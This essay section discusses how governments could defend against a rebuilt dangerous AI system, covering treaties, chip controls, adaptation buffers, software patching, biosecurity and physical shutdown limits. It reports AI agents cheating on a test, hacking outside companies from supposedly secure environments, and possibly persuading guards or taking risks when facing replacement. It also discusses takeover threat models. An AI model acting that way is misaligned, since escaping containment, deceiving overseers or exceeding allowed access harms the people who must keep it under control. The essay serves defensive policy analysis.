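Any authority strong enough to keep a system contained could misuse its power. The American bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broad enough to cover a coding agent that cheats on a task, so a Secretary who wanted to punish a particular company might easily find a reason. The action would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would have to report it to Congress, but a company could lose weeks of business before a court ruled. A narrower definition, or automatic review by a judge within a few days, would reduce this danger without delaying the first order.

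The treaty raises the same problem on a larger scale. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse its controls on computing and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, with little public oversight. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it, but it does not justify every feature of the draft. The Executive Council could amend the treaty without the consent of other members, so the United States and China could change the rules for everyone. A country that objected could leave only by giving up its large AI clusters. Adding council members from other regions would slow decisions, but more governments might then consider those decisions legitimate.

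The treaty uses access to AI chips to put pressure on countries that refuse to join. Members can keep using and buying chips under supervision, while sales to outsiders are normally refused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, somebody else would catch up within a couple of years. They expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every other country. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a mixed record. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

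A treaty also cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence to justify strikes on non-members, but lawyers disagree about whether that right allows an attack before the other side has used force. Even if members promised not to retaliate against one another, that promise would not bind a non-member they had bombed. Export bans and the threat of strikes could still make it very hard for a non-member to retrain a large system, but not to run a copy it already had.

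## Defending against a rebuild that succeeds

Inspections, chip controls and treaties could delay a rebuild for years, but probably not forever, because training keeps getting cheaper and a hidden copy needs only a few chips. Some researchers conclude that prevention mainly provides time, which governments should use to make the system's second appearance less harmful than its first.

### Adaptation buffers

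In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two things a government might try to restrict. The first is the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, which cost more every year, so few organisations can build them. The second is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which gets cheaper every year once somebody has achieved it. Toner compares this second case to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

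Someone has already achieved the contained system's abilities, so the cost of matching them will fall. Toner calls the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She would lengthen the buffer with modest delays, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, and with better forecasts of which abilities are coming. She opposes restricting a given level of ability indefinitely, which she expects would become more invasive and less effective every year.

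*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urged governments to work on adaptation as well as on changing what AI can do. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an article on the same framework, describes three kinds of measure: avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm and remedying what follows. If someone rebuilt a system that was good at hacking, a cloud company could refuse to rent them chips, hospitals could patch their software before an attack, and those that didn't could restore their records from backups afterwards.

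In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when a model is neither well-behaved nor under control. They also think people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves. That is a reason to start early, but also a problem for their approach, because a criminal gang can download a model faster than a water company can replace its equipment.

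### What defenders could do in a year

Suppose the authorities contain a system that can break into well-defended networks and help a novice make a known pathogen, and they expect a similar system to be freely available in 12 months. A year is optimistic, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by 3 to 10 months. The table shows one way to use the year. Toner suggested several of the measures as a sketch, because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

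| Period | Networks | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | Tell vital services how the system attacked, patch the flaws it used, make offline backups | Require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers |
| Months 4 to 8 | Search widely used software for similar flaws, fix the worst first | Stockpile masks and existing vaccines, expand monitoring for outbreaks |
| Months 9 to 12 | Replace equipment that nobody can update, practise working without networks | Practise rapid vaccine production, continue work on drugs that act against many viruses |

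Fixing most of the flaws may not be enough. Suppose a hospital's network has 20 flaws that the rebuilt system could exploit, and defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each one. If the chances are independent, defenders have only a 12% chance of fixing all 20. At 99% for each flaw, this rises to 82%. The hospital therefore also needs barriers between its systems, so that an intruder who gets into one cannot reach the others, and backups that the intruder cannot delete.

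### How quickly software defences improved in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. By early June, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, and Anthropic was giving a larger number of vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026).

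The best evidence that this helped comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compared large American technology companies that had access with Chinese and Russian ones that did not. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

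The share fell because the companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody was exploiting, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Some of the unexploited flaws might have been exploited later, in which case fixing them was worthwhile, but the study does not show that attacks became less common.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software had a harder time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not describing vulnerabilities. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, but its numbers come from Anthropic's record. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026)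 replies that this record covers only open-source projects, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Both accounts can be right, because a large company can assign paid engineers to its own code, while a volunteer with a full-time job cannot check hundreds of reports. During a buffer, paying people to check and fix flaws in open-source software might do more good than finding another 10,000 flaws.

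The buffer was short. About seven months after Glasswing began, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the later Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests. Frontier models had also become more capable. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), published by the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings. If so, the company may give defenders less of the early warning that Toner wants.

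A patch also protects only those who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. But installing updates in a hurry is risky too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In November 2026 companies blamed some outages on rapid patching, though the commentator Zvi (2026) was sarcastic in *AI #195* about their assurances that no cyberattack was involved.

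Some flaws need more than a patch. On 2 December 2026 the US government said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, and Anthropic and OpenAI later said they had found the weaknesses separately (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #87*). Replacing encryption is slow because both ends of a connection have to change. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for checking that data is genuine, was weaker than intended, but the main browsers accepted website certificates based on it until 2017. New encryption also cannot protect messages that somebody recorded before the switch.

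Glasswing's partners could use the dangerous model itself, an advantage that defenders might lack after a containment. OpenAI locked away the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody could use it to look for the flaws that a rebuilt version would find. Letting a few defenders use a contained system under guard would help them make better use of the buffer, but it would also create more opportunities for theft or escape.

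### Biological threats

Defences against disease depend on trials, factories and deliveries, which take longer than writing a software patch. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's experimental vaccine in March. Even with enormous effort, no Western country authorised a fully tested vaccine until Britain did in December, by which time well over a million people had died. Most people in poor countries waited much longer for a dose.

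AI could shorten the design stage further, but that stage was already the quickest in 2020. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about medicine in general. They would look for ways to speed up testing rather than assume either that AI will remove the delay or that nothing can.

A one-year buffer helps most against known pathogens, because governments can stockpile vaccines for them beforehand. Against an unknown pathogen, they would at first have to rely on measures that work against many diseases, such as masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection. DNA screening can stop some attackers from getting the materials they need, but only if suppliers everywhere do it. An extra year of prevention therefore helps more against biological dangers than against most software flaws, and defenders should start work before any incident.

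### Limiting what a rogue system could reach

Gruetzemacher's framework for AI systems operating outside anyone's control describes two kinds of resilience. The first keeps a system from reaching a position where people could never regain control. The second reduces the harm from the emergency shutdowns that regaining control might require.

For the first kind, Gruetzemacher proposes relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a much more intelligent system could not get around. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Power stations could keep manual shutdown switches that no network command can override. Restarting a station could require two people to be present.

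These barriers are only as reliable as the people who run them. The Stuxnet malware reached Iranian centrifuges on an isolated network, probably via a USB drive that somebody carried in. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading any one guard, it would have a 0.1% chance of persuading three if their decisions were independent. But a lie that fooled one might well fool the others, so the real protection would be weaker. Gruetzemacher accepts that persuasion remains a way in, and that it is unclear which organisation could identify and close all the other routes.

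The second kind of resilience means preparing for long interruptions to power, food, medicine and communications. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, some residents had no electricity for almost a year. A George Washington University study estimated 2,975 excess deaths in less than six months among about 3.3 million people. At the same rate, the United States would have around 300,000 deaths. The storm caused some of the harm directly, but Puerto Rico also received outside help that might be unavailable in a worldwide shutdown.

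Preparation can shorten the interruption. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled most of the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Staff handled cargo by hand and reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. They could do this partly because one copy of vital network data had survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine holding it offline. Maersk had this copy by luck, but a government can require vital services to keep such copies offline.

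Preparation should make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher thinks it might also deter an AI system planning to seize control, since the plan would be less likely to work. Deterrence seems the weaker argument, because it assumes a system that plans ahead and has something to lose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, were trying to cheat on a test. Gruetzemacher also notes that a system expecting to be replaced soon might take large risks anyway.

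### Keeping trusted AI systems running

Shutting down every AI system would remove tools that could help find a rebuild, as the players in Krueger's exercise discovered. Barnett would let people keep using existing systems that are not catastrophically dangerous, as would Scher and colleagues. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes how such systems could act as a "digital immune system". The models would learn what normal activity looks like, for instance on a network or in DNA orders, then flag anything unusual and begin to contain it before a person noticed.

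The trusted systems might be less capable than the rebuilt one, but there could be many more of them. A rebuilder hiding 16 chips could run only a few agents, while defenders could legally use whole data centres. Having more systems would help defenders search records and test software, but it would help less if the rebuilt system attacked in a way the weaker models could not understand.

Trust is also hard to establish. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, later helped METR analyse the records of the attack. That was reasonable, because a model that only reads transcripts has little chance to do harm and people can check its conclusions.

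Michael Vermeer, a RAND researcher, has proposed a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and destroy rogue copies. Gruetzemacher warns that it would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. Vermeer has also proposed "digital vermin", a program that would spread quickly and compete with the rogue system for computing resources. If responders lost control of either, they would have two systems to contain. It would be safer for trusted models to search and report, and for people to disconnect machines.

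Defensive AI could also prolong the race that produced the danger. A company could argue that it needs a stronger model in case the rebuilt system is stronger than present ones, and its rivals could argue the same. Other governments could not easily tell whether a model was built to find flaws and fix them or to find flaws and attack. Mosk warns that restricting access to Mythos created a gap in software security between countries, which gives those left out a reason to build their own models. Sharing patches widely would reduce that incentive without requiring anyone to share the model.

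Governments could allow companies to run existing models for defence while requiring separate permission to train new ones. But Barnett expects restraint to become harder as society depends more on AI. A hospital that relies on AI for its security would be hard to disconnect from it in an emergency. Vital services should therefore be able to operate, at least for a while, without the AI that protects them.

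### When there may be no second chance

Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI. Societies have often adapted to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI takeover. Even for misuse, she thinks several new threats arriving within a few years could overwhelm defenders.

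Barnett puts prevention first because controlling a trained model is much harder than preventing its training. He also wants to prevent systems that are not directly dangerous but could automate AI research, since they could produce a dangerous successor. A rebuild of such a system might leave defenders very little buffer, because AI could soon surpass the abilities they had prepared for.

The main argument on the other side is that prevention takes so much effort and money. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and that it was at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. Large clusters of chips are a similar bottleneck for training a frontier model today, but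 not for running a copy.

The value of a delay depends on whether people can recover from a failure. If the chance of a rebuild is 10% each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 88%. Halving the yearly chance lowers this only to 64%. For a hacking system, that reduction would be worthwhile even if prevention eventually failed, because defenders could use the extra years to fix software and practise recovery. But a 64% chance would be intolerable for a system that could defeat organised human resistance. Prevention would have to be almost perfect until researchers could make such systems safe. Scher and colleagues intend their treaty to be used in this way.

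People who have contained a system once have some evidence that they can resist it, so adaptation is more promising against a rebuild than against a new and stronger system. But they may have succeeded because the first system made a mistake, or because its developer could switch off most of the copies. A rebuilt system could learn from public accounts of the first attempt and have an owner who wants it to succeed. If containment only narrowly succeeded, governments should assume that the next attempt could go worse, and prioritise stopping the rebuild while they strengthen their defences.
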